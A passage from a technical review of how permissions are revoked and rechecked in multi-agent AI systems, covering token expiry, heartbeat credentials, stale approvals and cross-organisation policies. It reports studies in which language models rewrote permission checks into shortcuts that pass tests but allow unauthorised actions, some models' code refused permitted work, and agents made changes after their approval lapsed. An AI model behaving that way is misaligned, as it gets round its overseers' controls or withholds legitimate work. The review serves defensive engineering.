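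Parakhin ran two other scenarios, in which the ranking changed. One had ten slow payment agents in a delegation chain three levels deep. In the other, five agents suddenly became more active, and the system detected this and withdrew their permissions automatically. These are the average numbers of unauthorised operations in ten runs:

| Strategy | Payment agents | Sudden burst |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | 14.9 | 108.0 |
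| Check on use | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiry by time | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Expiry by number of operations | 32.3 | 16.0 |

Check on use did best in the burst because the agents checked every ten ticks, while tokens with a time limit outlasted the whole simulation. Among the payment agents, counting operations had no advantage over a time limit and left withdrawn permissions in use for longest, up to 37 ticks on average, compared with 20 for expiry by time. An agent that performs one operation an hour could keep a 50-operation token for two days. Putting both limits on a token seems sensible, because the bound is then the smaller of n and v × L.

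The proof also covers only one permission at a time. If ten agents in a chain each hold a token for 60 operations, they could perform up to 600 between them after a withdrawal. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with money. If an agent that may spend 100 units creates two successors and each receives a copy of its grant, they can spend 200 together. The paper's system instead divides the remaining allowance among the successors. A coordinator with 50 operations could likewise keep 20, give 20 to the coding agent and give 10 to the phone agent, so the total would stay at 50.

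In Parakhin's design, the agent's own counter triggers the request for a new token, so an agent under an attacker's control could avoid the limit by not counting. The services that accept the token would have to count its operations instead. If three services each counted to 50 separately, the agent could perform 150 operations. A shared count would prevent this, but the services would have to consult it before each operation, which removes most of the reason for having a token. Giving each service its own share of the 50 would add less overhead.

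Even a correct count of operations doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the limit. For the payroll rule, a single e-mail could disclose the whole salary file.

### When a notice arrives but has no effect

The bound for immediate notice assumes that the notice reaches every enforcement point. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a notice reaches a receiver but can't be passed on to the enforcement points. They set up eight tool gateways on cloud servers and two receivers, each of which passed withdrawal notices from Keycloak, a widely used identity server, to four of the gateways. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working.

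That receiver acknowledged every notice and stored it, so the withdrawal looked successful to the sender. Its four gateways still accepted the old permission, and 112 of 225 calls created files or database entries. The result was identical in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of servers. The set-up made the blocked receiver responsible for 112 of the calls, so the proportion does not show how often such faults occur.

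Liu and colleagues divide a withdrawal into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender queues a signed notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver verifies and stores the notice.
5. Every gateway begins to refuse the permission and returns a receipt.
6. No forbidden effect occurs at any gateway during a fixed observation period.

The first four stages look the same whether or not the last connection fails, so they can't show whether the withdrawal worked. If an administrator's screen shows success at stage three or four, that means only that a message was delivered.

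The researchers also withdrew permission from a live agent running gpt-4.1-mini partway through file and database tasks. When the notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notice got no further than the receiver, 344 calls went through, and 145 of them changed files or databases. The agent completed only 4 of its 60 task runs, so these counts are poor evidence of how much damage a more capable agent would do.

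### A fresh check for high-impact actions

For actions such as sending payroll data, the company could have the enforcement point check with the authority each time instead of relying on stored permissions. A lost withdrawal notice would then do no harm, if the enforcement point blocks the action whenever the authority does not respond. An action could still go ahead if its permission was withdrawn just after the check, but the gap between check and action is usually much shorter than a token's lifetime.

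The main objection is that renewing tokens takes time. Parakhin estimates that if each token covers n operations and renewal takes one tick, 1/n of operations need a round trip to the authority. That is 2 per cent for 50-operation tokens and 10 per cent for 10-operation tokens. These figures understate the delay for a fast agent. The sales agent uses up 50 operations in half a tick, so if it waited a full tick for each renewal, it would spend two-thirds of its time waiting. Checking before every operation would be far slower still.

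Few agents that send e-mail work at that speed, so the company can use Goujon's arrangement, in which high-risk actions need a live decision. Reading payroll data, making payments and messaging outsiders would count as high-risk, and tokens would authorize all other actions.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a compromise. The service checks for a withdrawal before issuing each short-lived token and ties the token to a key in the agent's secure hardware. When a withdrawal notice arrives, the hardware destroys the key. If the notice never arrives, the token works until it expires, but the agent cannot get another.

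### Withdrawing authority down a chain of agents

Attenuation keeps the coding agent from receiving more authority than the coordinator had at the time of delegation, but it does not revoke the agent's authority later. If the manager withdraws the coordinator's authority, the coding agent's token still has the same conditions, signature and expiry time, so a service that examines only that token will accept it.

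In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three language models repeatedly rewrite permission-checking programs to make them run more efficiently. One shortcut was to store the result of a check and reuse it until the token's version number changed. Programs with this shortcut passed all the initial tests. The researchers then introduced new conditions, such as permissions that depended on a grant further up the chain. Withdrawing that grant made a token invalid without changing its version number, so a program with this shortcut could keep accepting the token.

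Under the new conditions, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised allowed unauthorised actions. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's tended instead to refuse permitted work. The original programs, which checked the actual permission on every request, also stayed correct. The researchers chose conditions that would break such shortcuts, so 22 out of 24 is not a typical failure rate. Still, the result shows that a stored check can be safe when an engineer writes it and become unsafe when the company later adds delegation.

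One remedy is to check the whole chain. In their work on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang consider a descendant that was offline when the system revoked its ancestor and later presents a record that was valid when issued. Their system stores each agent's full ancestry and compares it with a list of revoked ancestors when an action takes effect. The same check would work for the company's coding agent if the service has a current list.

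### Which agents should lose authority

Cancelling every permission below the coordinator can remove access that agents should keep. Suppose the finance director has separately authorised an audit agent, which has also given the coding agent permission to read the overtime file. The coding agent has passed its permission on to the phone agent. If the coordinator's delegation ends, the coding and phone agents should still be able to do the audit work.

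Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. Let G be the graph of delegations, and let reach(G) be the set of agents whose authority can be traced back to a trusted starting point, such as the manager or the finance director. Withdrawing a delegation e should remove

reach(G) \ reach(G − e)

which is the set of agents that had authority before and have no remaining route to it afterwards. In the example this set is empty, because the route through the audit agent survives. A system that cancels everything below the coordinator's delegation would wrongly stop both agents. The opposite error is also possible. If the phone agent were registered in another department's system and depended only on the coordinator, a withdrawal confined to the first system would miss it.

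Shared agents, which receive authority from more than one source, seem to be common enough for this to matter. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and 13 of them had at least one shared agent. Across 20 runs of each combination, cancelling everything below a withdrawn delegation would have stopped shared agents in 320 cases where they still had authority through another valid route. These were replayed workflows, so the numbers do not measure withdrawals in real companies.

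If the coordinator's and the audit agent's delegations are withdrawn together, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will find that the coding agent still has a route through the other, so it will stop no agents. The system should remove both delegations from the graph before looking for agents with no route left.

The formula assumes that any one route is enough, but if a task requires approval from both the manager and the finance director, losing either approval should end the permission. VERA also determines only who should lose authority, and leaves other systems to deliver the withdrawal.

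### Heartbeat-bound credentials

When agents create other agents on many machines, it is difficult to find every descendant and notify it that a permission has been withdrawn. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) removes the need for this notice by making each agent's credential depend on regular heartbeat signals from its parent.

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends this heartbeat to its children.
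2. A child attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the request with its own key.
3. The service verifies both signatures, confirms that the credential belongs to that parent, and compares the heartbeat's number with its own clock.
4. If the heartbeat is more than three periods old, the service refuses the request.

To withdraw authority, the company stops the parent. Its children cannot produce new heartbeats, and their last one soon goes out of date. The service needs only its clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so this works even when it has no connection to a central authority. The longest time a child can continue is

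W ≤ M + h + ε

where M is the maximum age of a heartbeat, h is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10, the limit is 40 seconds plus the clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

In a test with shorter settings, five working agents made 48 more calls in the 11.9 seconds after their coordinator stopped. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had most of an hour left. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, stopping the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

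Both groups of five agents made about four calls per second, so heartbeats reduced the number of calls only by shortening the time a withdrawn permission kept working. Heartbeats are a form of time-based expiry, so the damage still grows with the rate of calls. At 100 calls per second, a 40-second window would permit 4,000 calls. It would help to also limit the number of operations.

Heartbeats also have weaknesses that an attacker or an ordinary fault could expose:

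- If the service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the window grows to 70 seconds.
- An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the company then has to reach every service over the network to stop them.
- A connection failure of more than about 40 seconds stops legitimate agents too. With random losses of 10 per cent of heartbeats, simulated services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of attempts.

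Stopping one child while its siblings continue is less secure than stopping the parent. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that child. But all the children receive the same heartbeat, so that child could get a copy from a sibling.

### Work already under way

An expired token or a missing heartbeat does not stop work that has already passed its last permission check. Suppose that at 16:55 the coordinator gives the mail server a report to send at 18:00. The mail server checks the permission and queues the message. At 17:00 the finance director withdraws her approval, the coordinator's token stops working, and the coordinator shuts down. The mail server still sends the report at 18:00 because it does not check the permission again.

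Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs that a task has stopped are not enough:

| Sign | What it confirms | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | The service has accepted the request to cancel | The underlying work may finish anyway |
| The agent's process exits | One program has stopped | Queued jobs, scheduled tasks and other agents may continue |
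| A server revokes a token | The server no longer accepts that token | Work accepted earlier, or tokens derived from it, may still take effect |

The protocol has two main parts. First, a central ledger retires the old authority, so that nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. Then each service that can carry out a protected action installs a barrier, and from then on the service refuses any action that depends on the retired authority, including work scheduled earlier.

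The barrier stops the 18:00 e-mail only if the mail server makes its final permission check when it sends the message. If the server makes that check when it queues the message, the e-mail counts as already released and will still go out. The protocol does not recall or undo released actions, but it requires a receipt for each one, so the company at least knows what is going to happen.

The system must also check for work in transit, because two services can both correctly report empty queues while a message is travelling between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give each transfer an identifier and match every message sent with a record of its outcome. The protocol reports that the old authority is finished only when the evidence is complete and shows no remaining work. It reports any remaining work it finds and returns "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, and neither result changes to success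 just because time has passed.

Work that has another valid grant may continue, but only after an explicit switch to that grant. If the coding agent began reading the overtime file under the manager's grant and that grant is withdrawn, the system must make a new decision under the finance director's grant and record the change in a single step. The remaining operation must stay the same, and its effects must not widen. Without the switch, the agent could keep using the withdrawn grant while citing the other one.

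Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases in a local program. In the two cases where the controller only cancelled the task, the service acknowledged the cancellation, but a late action still took effect. Retiring the authority in the ledger without a barrier did not stop the late action either. With the barrier, the service refused the late action, even after a restart and when a process with an outdated copy of the records attempted it.

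These results show that the last check must happen at the service that carries out the action. They do not show that existing services can perform that check, because the tests included no outside providers. The supplier's chat app, for example, probably gives the company no way to install a barrier. The result for any message the phone agent had scheduled there would remain indeterminate until the message went out or somebody deleted it.

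## When other agents' actions change the facts behind a decision

Two agents can break a rule together even when nobody has withdrawn a permission and every enforcement point has the current policy. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives a minimal example. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents, here the coordinator and the phone agent, each want to transfer 1 credit, and the rule is

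deny if spent today + amount > daily limit

The rule fails when both checks happen before either transfer:

| Step | Coordinator | Phone agent | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, allow | | 9 |
| 2 | | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, allow | 9 |
| 3 | Transfer | | 10 |
| 4 | | Transfer | 11 |

Each decision was correct when the decision point made it, but the first transfer used the last credit. Peng calls this failure stale authorization, which means acting on an allow decision after the facts that justified it have changed. Keeping a history of agents' actions does not prevent it, because the history was accurate at both checks.

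The database may not detect a conflict either, because the transfers take money from different accounts and neither overwrites the other's data. They conflict only through the team's total. That total is part of what Peng calls policy state, meaning the changeable facts a policy reads, such as budgets, stock levels and approvals.

In a larger test, 256 transfers were attempted against a budget with room for 50. When the calling program looked up the total and passed it to the policy engine Cedar, about 81 transfers went through on average. Cedar applied the rule correctly to the numbers it received, but nothing prevented the total from changing before the money moved.

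### Approvals that outlast their facts

Human approval can lengthen the time between check and action from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the coordinator's transfer needs the manager's approval, and the phone agent spends the last credit while she is deciding. If the system treats her approval as final, the team goes over budget by spending 11 credits. If the system checks the budget again, it refuses a transfer she has just approved, and someone has to resolve the conflict.

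Some widely used frameworks do not recheck an approval before acting on it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands development kit run an approved call without rereading the approval policy or any outside facts. In 23 LangChain runs, the facts behind an approval changed before the approved call ran, and LangChain carried out all 28 resulting writes. The paper also lists five security flaws, since fixed, in which an approval stayed in force after something it depended on changed. In one, the agent product OpenClaw ran a script that somebody had rewritten after it was approved.

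An agent's own actions can also invalidate its approval. In the LangChain tests, all five models put two updates to the same ticket in one message, and both updates received approval for version 7 of the ticket. The first update created version 8, but LangChain still applied the second.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) produced a similar fault with a coding agent in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*. One session queued a change to a file for approval, a second session changed the same file, and the first session's approved change then overwrote the newer work. Only one live run reached this test, so it shows that the fault can happen but not how common it is.

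Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. The prompt told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change, out of 36 unless it gives another total:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
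| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The first column is a partly unfair test of the models, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agents had no way to discover the change. The last column is a better test because every agent could have asked for the current status, but only GPT-5.6 Sol did so regularly. A notice works well for the stronger models if it arrives before they act, but no system can guarantee that it will.

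### When concurrent decisions count as correct

Peng defines a standard called policy-state serializability. It applies to a history of finished operations, each of which the system has either allowed or denied. The history meets the standard if somebody could arrange the operations in a one-at-a-time order with these properties:

1. If one operation finished before another began, it comes earlier in the order.
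2. Each decision is the one the policy gives on the facts just before that operation's place in the order.
3. Each allowed operation takes effect at its place.
4. Denied operations have no effect.
5. The order produces the same effects and the same final facts as the real history.

In symbols, let Sᵢ be the policy state just before operation i. Then

dᵢ = Pᵢ(reqᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ))

Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ) if dᵢ = allow, and Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if dᵢ = deny

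where req is the request, Q looks up the facts that the policy P needs, d is the decision and E is the effect of the action.

The two transfers fail this test. If the coordinator's transfer comes first, the total rises to 10 and the policy denies the phone agent's. If the phone agent's comes first, the policy denies the coordinator's. No order allows both, so a total of 11 is always an error. Denying both would also be an error, because whichever came first should be allowed.

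The operations may still overlap, as long as a suitable order exists. The standard also doesn't cover operations waiting for approval, so a system can meet it and still refuse a transfer the manager approved if the budget ran out while she was deciding.

### Four ways to protect a decision

There are four common remedies, which treat the two transfers as follows:

| Remedy | Coordinator's transfer | Phone agent's transfer | If a person must approve the first transfer |
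|---|---|---|---|
| One global lock | Takes the lock, checks, spends, releases the lock | Waits, finds 10 spent, refused | Everyone waits, or the system releases the lock and must check again |
| Rule inside a database transaction | Checks and spends in one transaction | Refused once the database has ordered the two | The system must check again |
| Reservation | Sets the last credit aside, then spends it | Refused, because no credit is free | The credit stays set aside |
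| Fresh check at commit | Checks again in the same step as it spends | Checks again, refused | The approval may be lost |

A global lock is simple, but it makes unrelated teams wait for each other. A transaction avoids much of that waiting but puts the rule in the payment code. Changing the policy then means changing trusted software, and the policy system can no longer identify which facts a decision used.

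Reservations are the best protection for a pending approval, but they work only for things a system can set aside, such as money, stock or seats. If a rule requires that nobody has flagged a customer for fraud, it is better to check again when the manager answers, because freezing that fact would mean blocking new fraud warnings in the meantime.

The fresh check has to be part of the same step as the action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that read a database record, checked it and then wrote to it in a separate command. When the researchers forced a change between the check and the write, the program made unsafe writes in 45.5 per cent of trials, the same rate as a program with no check. With randomly timed changes, the rate was at most 0.2 per cent. Ordinary testing could easily miss a fault that rare, and an attacker who can time a change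 could still exploit it.

An expiry time on approvals does not replace checking whether the facts have changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short limit rejects approvals that follow a careful review, while a long one misses changes made soon after the request. When they instead compared the file's revision number as part of the write, the system blocked all 160 conflicting writes and carried out all 140 valid ones.

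### How MasuGate combines the remedies

Peng's system, MasuGate, keeps the rules in a separate policy, as Cedar does. It also uses provider contracts to protect the facts those rules depend on. A provider is the trusted software that holds the facts and carries out the actions, such as a payment service. Its contract lists the facts that policies may read, the actions that agents may request, and the scopes that each fact or action involves. A scope names something that one operation must not change while another is relying on it, for example `team-budget:research`.

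When an agent requests a transfer, MasuGate does the following:

1. It works out which scopes the policy will read and which scopes the transfer will read or change.
2. It locks those scopes and leaves all others free.
3. It gets the current facts from the provider and evaluates the policy.
4. If the answer is allow, the provider makes the transfer before MasuGate releases the locks. If the answer is deny, nothing happens except an entry in the record.
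5. If a person must approve, MasuGate either reserves the money, holds the scope so that competing requests wait, or plans a fresh check for when the answer arrives.

The agent receives the result of the transfer and never holds an allow decision that it could use later. Peng proves that this satisfies policy-state serializability if the contracts are sound, which requires

policy reads ∪ action reads ∪ action writes ⊆ protected scopes

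for every operation. A contract that lists too many scopes only slows things down. If it omits one, MasuGate does not protect it and the guarantee no longer applies.

In the test with 256 transfers, MasuGate, a global lock and a hand-written transaction each allowed exactly 50, so the reason to prefer MasuGate has to be speed or convenience. With 16 separate budgets and almost no work per transfer, MasuGate handled 88.9 transfers a second, about the same as the hand-written transaction and 13 per cent fewer than the global lock. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86.4 a second and the global lock 52.7. Five changes to the rules, such as a new limit for each agent, required changing 4 lines of trusted code with MasuGate and 22 with the hand-written transaction.

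Peng then made one transfer wait for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competitor for the same budget arrived:

| Method | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Approved transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Global lock, held throughout | 0 of 16 | Completed |
| Global lock, released and checked again | 16 of 16 | Lost |
| MasuGate with a fresh check | 16 of 16 | Lost |
| MasuGate with a hold | 16 of 16 | Completed |
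| MasuGate with a reservation | 16 of 16 | Completed |

The competitor was refused after about a second with a hold and immediately with a reservation. In a busier version with 64 teams, the fresh check lost every pending approval, while holds and reservations lost none. But only 7.5 per cent of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait with holds, and 12.4 per cent with reservations. Peng attributes this to queues in the prototype.

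The last experiment imitated purchasing by agents that shared budgets and stock. It compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and with Omnigent, another product for controlling agents. These are averages over five runs of 256 purchases:

| System | Purchases completed | Valid purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate | 70.6 | 70.6 |

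The toolkit's own cost counter, which checks and charges in one step, never exceeded its limit. The toolkit's errors involved team budgets and stock, where the test got a decision first and changed the database afterwards. The results are good evidence for making the decision and the action a single step, but they don't show that either product would fail if a company connected it to the database more carefully. The agents were scripts without language models, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real agents conflict.

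### Whether a changed fact should stop the action

A fresh check can test whether anything has changed or whether the action is still allowed. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting a role. In 1,600 trials with a harmless change, such as a new audit note, checking the record's version number blocked 80 per cent of the actions, while checking the rule's own conditions blocked none. Both methods stopped every unsafe write that the declared rules covered.

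The version check was safer when the rules were incomplete. The researchers added five dangers that the rules did not cover, including an expired approval. The check on conditions missed all five, while the version check caught the three that changed the record.

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, offer a similar choice but apply it to everything the agent saw while it was reasoning. An agent that orders supplies may have read the stock level, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and the manager's approval. In simplified notation, the order can go ahead if

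strict mode: value now = value seen, for every input, and policy now = policy seen

recertifying mode: Φ(order, all current values, current policy) = true

where Φ is a test that the company has registered in advance. In both modes the system keeps the values it relies on from changing until the order is final.

The recertifying test has to consider all the values together. Suppose an agent wants to order 40 units when the company has 20 on order and a limit of 100. The order is still acceptable if the amount already on order rises to 45, which makes the total 85, or if the limit falls to 80, since the total is then only 60. If both happen, the total of 85 exceeds the limit of 80, and checking each change separately would miss the violation.

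He and Yu tested both modes on simulated purchases in which up to 30 per cent of the transactions had an input change during reasoning. When inputs changed in 20 per cent of transactions, strict mode completed 80.1 per cent, as expected, because it rejects every changed case. Recertifying mode completed 92.8 per cent, including nearly two-thirds of the transactions that strict mode refused. Protection added an average of 3.22 milliseconds, which is very little compared with the 1.4 seconds that an agent spent reasoning.

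The 92.8 per cent figure may be unreliable, because the paper contradicts itself about what counts as a valid order. In one test case, 45 units are already on order and a new order for 60 would bring the total to 105, above the limit of 80. He and Yu's explanation gives these numbers as an example of an invalid order, but their results list the same order as valid and report that recertifying mode always accepted it. This may be a mistake in the write-up or a fault in the test program. If the program is at fault, some of the rescued transactions should not have gone through.

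Even a perfect recertifying test shows only that the order is permissible now, not that the agent would still choose it. If the coordinator orders 40 units because stock is low, and another agent restocks the shelves in the meantime, the order may be within budget but unnecessary. Strict mode would refuse it because the stock level had changed. The company could use strict mode for payments and anything involving payroll data, and recertify routine orders where a mistake is cheap.

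The explanation an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it retries the unsafe action. When Zheng and colleagues told four small models that a version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried the same unsafe action again in 48.2 per cent of cases. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, they did so in 1.6 per cent.

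### Systems that do not take part

These guarantees hold only if everything that can change a relevant fact follows the same procedure. An administrator who edits the budget table directly bypasses MasuGate's locks. Zheng and colleagues had one program delete a file's record while another was adding a reference to that file. The delete command looked for references first, but in all 100 trials it missed the one being added. The fault disappeared when both programs took the same lock, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

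The problem is harder when the permission is in one system and the action is in another. In the same researchers' tests, a database that asked a separate service for authorisation made unsafe writes in 9.1 per cent of trials with forced timing, because the permission could end after the service answered but before the write.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is a reservation that passes between the two systems. The approval service issues a single-use permit for one exact action on one version of the record, and the other service uses up the permit in the same step as the write. Like other tokens, the permit keeps working after the manager changes her mind, for at most

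τ + 2ε

where τ is the permit's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either system's clock. A short lifetime limits the damage but can block legitimate work. On cloud servers, about 96 per cent of actions on separate records finished within 100 milliseconds. On a desktop computer where one program handled all the requests, almost none did. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded each time, because its write made the other fifteen permits obsolete.

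Such permits work only if both systems support them, but a bank or a supplier's chat app usually gives the company no way to lock or reserve anything. He and Yu prove that if a checking system cannot tell a valid action from an invalid one, it must refuse both or risk allowing the invalid one. If a supplier changes its terms without telling the company, no check at the company can detect the change.

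If an action can't be undone, a stale decision behind it can't be corrected afterwards. *Cordon* (2026) holds back all external effects of a task, such as e-mails, until it has checked the task as a whole. This suits a final report, but it is less useful when the phone agent has to ask a supplier a question and can't continue without the answer.

For payments, Peng suggests a procedure that MasuGate does not yet implement:

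1. Reserve the money in the company's own budget.
2. Record the intended payment under a unique number.
3. Send the payment to the bank with that number, so that a repeated request does not pay twice.
4. Spend the reservation if the bank confirms the payment, and release it if the bank refuses.
5. If the outcome is unclear, keep the money set aside until somebody finds out.

He and Yu are equally strict about the last step and do not accept a timeout as proof that an action failed, since the bank may have paid and its reply been lost. A lost reply can therefore tie up part of the team's budget for days. The procedure also protects only the company's own facts. If the supplier cancels the order just before the money arrives, the company has stayed within its budget but still has to ask for a refund.

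## When agents answer to different organisations

The company can decide what its payroll rule forbids and which version is current, but only for its own agents. Suppose its accounting firm runs an audit agent that sends requests to the coordinator through A2A. Both organisations' rules apply to any exchange between the two agents, and nobody has the authority to change both sets. The organisations can therefore have a single policy only by agreeing on how to combine their rules.

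### One agent under several policies

*Unified Support for Heterogeneous Security Policies in Distributed Systems* (Minsky and Ungureanu, 1998) describes a software agent that works across systems built by different people, each with its own security policy. In an example from Minsky and Ungureanu's *Trust Management Under Law-Governed Interaction*, an agent has a military-style clearance level and also holds permissions for particular resources. When it reads financial information, it comes under a "Chinese Wall" rule, where what it has already read determines what it may read next. If each policy has its own language and enforcement software, the combination soon becomes unmanageable.

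Their solution, law-governed interaction, is a single mechanism that can enforce many policies. Each policy is an explicit "law" for a group of agents, and each agent has a controller, a trusted program that handles its messages. Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, define a group as

G = ⟨L, A, CS, M⟩

where L is the law, A is the set of agents, CS is their control states and M is the set of messages they can exchange under the law. A control state is a short record about one agent, such as its role or remaining budget, and only the agent's controller can change it. Their main example is a database that limits how many queries its clients make:

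1. A regulator gives a client a budget of, say, five queries, and the client's controller records it.
2. When the client sends a query, the controller checks that the budget is above zero, subtracts one and forwards the query.
3. If the client gives two queries to another client, its controller subtracts them and the other client's controller adds them.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, the controller stops forwarding queries.

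Each decision depends only on the event and that agent's control state, so the controller need not query a central server. Any controller can enforce any law, and one controller can serve agents under different laws. The coordinator could therefore work with the coding agent under the company's law and with the audit agent under a law that both companies accept. Joining a group is voluntary, but a service can refuse every message sent outside its law, which in practice forces its users to join.

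This lets different policies exist in one system, but two policies can still apply to the same message. *Flexible Regulation of Distributed Coalitions* (Ao and Minsky, 2003) considers a coalition of companies that share a policy and each have an internal policy as well. A transaction between two members then falls under three policies, and the two internal ones may have been written independently.

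### Four ways to combine rules

Suppose the audit agent asks the coordinator for last month's overtime hours, listed by employee name, in an unencrypted e-mail. Three sets of rules apply:

- The company has made an exception to its payroll rule for the audit, but only for hours without names.
- The accounting firm lets its agents receive any client records.
- The contract between them allows overtime hours to be sent, with or without names, but only with encryption.

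Let C, F and M be the sets of actions that the company, the firm and the contract allow.

| Method | The request as made | What the coordinator may send |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies must allow: C ∩ F | Refused | Hours without names, encrypted or not |
| Either company may allow: C ∪ F | Sent | Hours with names, encrypted or not |
| Ranked order, contract first | Refused | Hours with names, if encrypted |
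| Shared minimum with stricter local rules: M ∩ C ∩ F | Refused | Hours without names, if encrypted |

The second method lets the firm authorise its own request, so it is unsuitable for anything confidential. It could work for a low-risk decision that either company is entitled to make, such as moving a meeting. The ranked order gives a clear answer, but it overrides the company's ban on names, perhaps without the payroll staff knowing. The first and last methods both respect that ban. If the company deleted the ban by mistake, names could go out unencrypted under the first method, but the shared minimum would still require encryption.

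The methods also differ when a policy has no rule for a request. If the firm has no rule about overtime files, a system that ranks the policies can move on to the next one. A system that requires both companies' permission needs a default for missing rules, and for payroll data that default should be to deny access.

Some of these choices are already built into policy engines. In Cedar, a ban always overrides a permission, as noted in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026). XACML, an older policy language, lets the policy author choose how to resolve conflicts within each set of policies. According to the paper, Open Policy Agent relies on the order in which it loads bundles of rules. Two companies that agree on the same written rules could therefore get different decisions if they use different engines.

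### A shared minimum in KYA

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) applies the shared minimum to risk scores. KYA, short for "Know Your Agents", is an open-source system from Quadri's company, Veldt Labs, with adapters for more than 15 agent frameworks. It scores each agent by adding up weights for factors such as the data the agent can read and the tools it can use, then multiplies the score for some combinations of factors.

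Weights can come from the platform's default settings, from a customer's own settings, or from a signed recommendation sent by an outside party. A higher weight is stricter because it raises the agent's score. If W₀ is the default and u is a customer's new setting, KYA requires

u(s, k) ≥ W₀(s, k)

for every scope s and key k, which together identify the weight. In one example, the default weight for personal data is 12 and a customer raises it to 30. A setting of 10 would be rejected, whether it came from the customer or from a recommendation.

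Quadri's proof that weights never fall assumes that after each change KYA keeps the larger of the old and new values:

Wₜ₊₁ = max(Wₜ, u)

However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the program compares a new setting with the default or with the current value. A customer should therefore test whether a recommendation of 20 can replace its own setting of 30. The proof also does not cover changes by the platform's administrators, who may lower the default.

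Before applying an outside recommendation, KYA verifies its signature, checks its expiry date, confirms that it doesn't loosen anything, and waits for a person at the customer to approve it. In a worked example, one bank misses a sanctions match, and the central service recommends that other banks raise a multiplier from 1.20 to 1.30. This raises the score of another bank's screening agent from 34 to 38. The banks share counts of events but no customer records. An attacker who stole the service's signing key could propose needless restrictions but could not push a weight below the default.

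In tests, the four checks stopped all 1,200 faulty or unapproved recommendations. Each recommendation was designed to fail a particular check, so this shows only that the checks work as specified. KYA blocked or flagged 89 per cent of 1,200 attack prompts, but a flag doesn't stop the action. Neither test involved separate organisations exchanging recommendations in normal use. The weights come from expert judgement rather than data on real incidents.

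KYA identifies each version of an agent by a hash of its content. The hash covers 18 fields, including the system prompt, model, tools and required roles, and leaves out counters and timestamps. This helps between companies, because each could have a "version 13" with different contents. If their hashes match, the companies have the same definition of the agent, which is a form of view consistency. But hashes have no order, so they can't show which of two versions is newer. The 18 fields also omit the risk weights, so two companies with identical hashes could still score the agent differently.

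### How mild risk scores add up to a block

Combining scores from two companies can block an action that each would allow separately. Kaptein and colleagues' formula, 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), estimates the chance that an action breaks at least one policy, where πⱼ is the score from policy j. If ten policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

Suppose the company and the accounting firm each have ten such policies and block anything scoring above 0.5. Each would allow the e-mail. If they put all 20 policies into one engine, the score rises to about 0.64 and the engine blocks the e-mail, even though neither organisation has made a rule stricter.

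The formula treats the policies as independent, but two companies probably have many rules about the same risks. If each of ten policies has a 0.05 chance of being violated, the true chance of at least one violation could be as low as 0.05, if all ten detect the same fault, or as high as 0.50, if no two violations can happen together. If the firm's ten policies are copies of the company's, adding them raises the score from 0.40 to 0.64 without changing the true risk.

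It would be better if each company calculated its own score and applied its own limit, and the action went ahead only when both companies allowed it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a mode that only records its scores, and checking those scores against a representative sample of past tasks, before the policy can block anything.

### When refusing also breaks a rule

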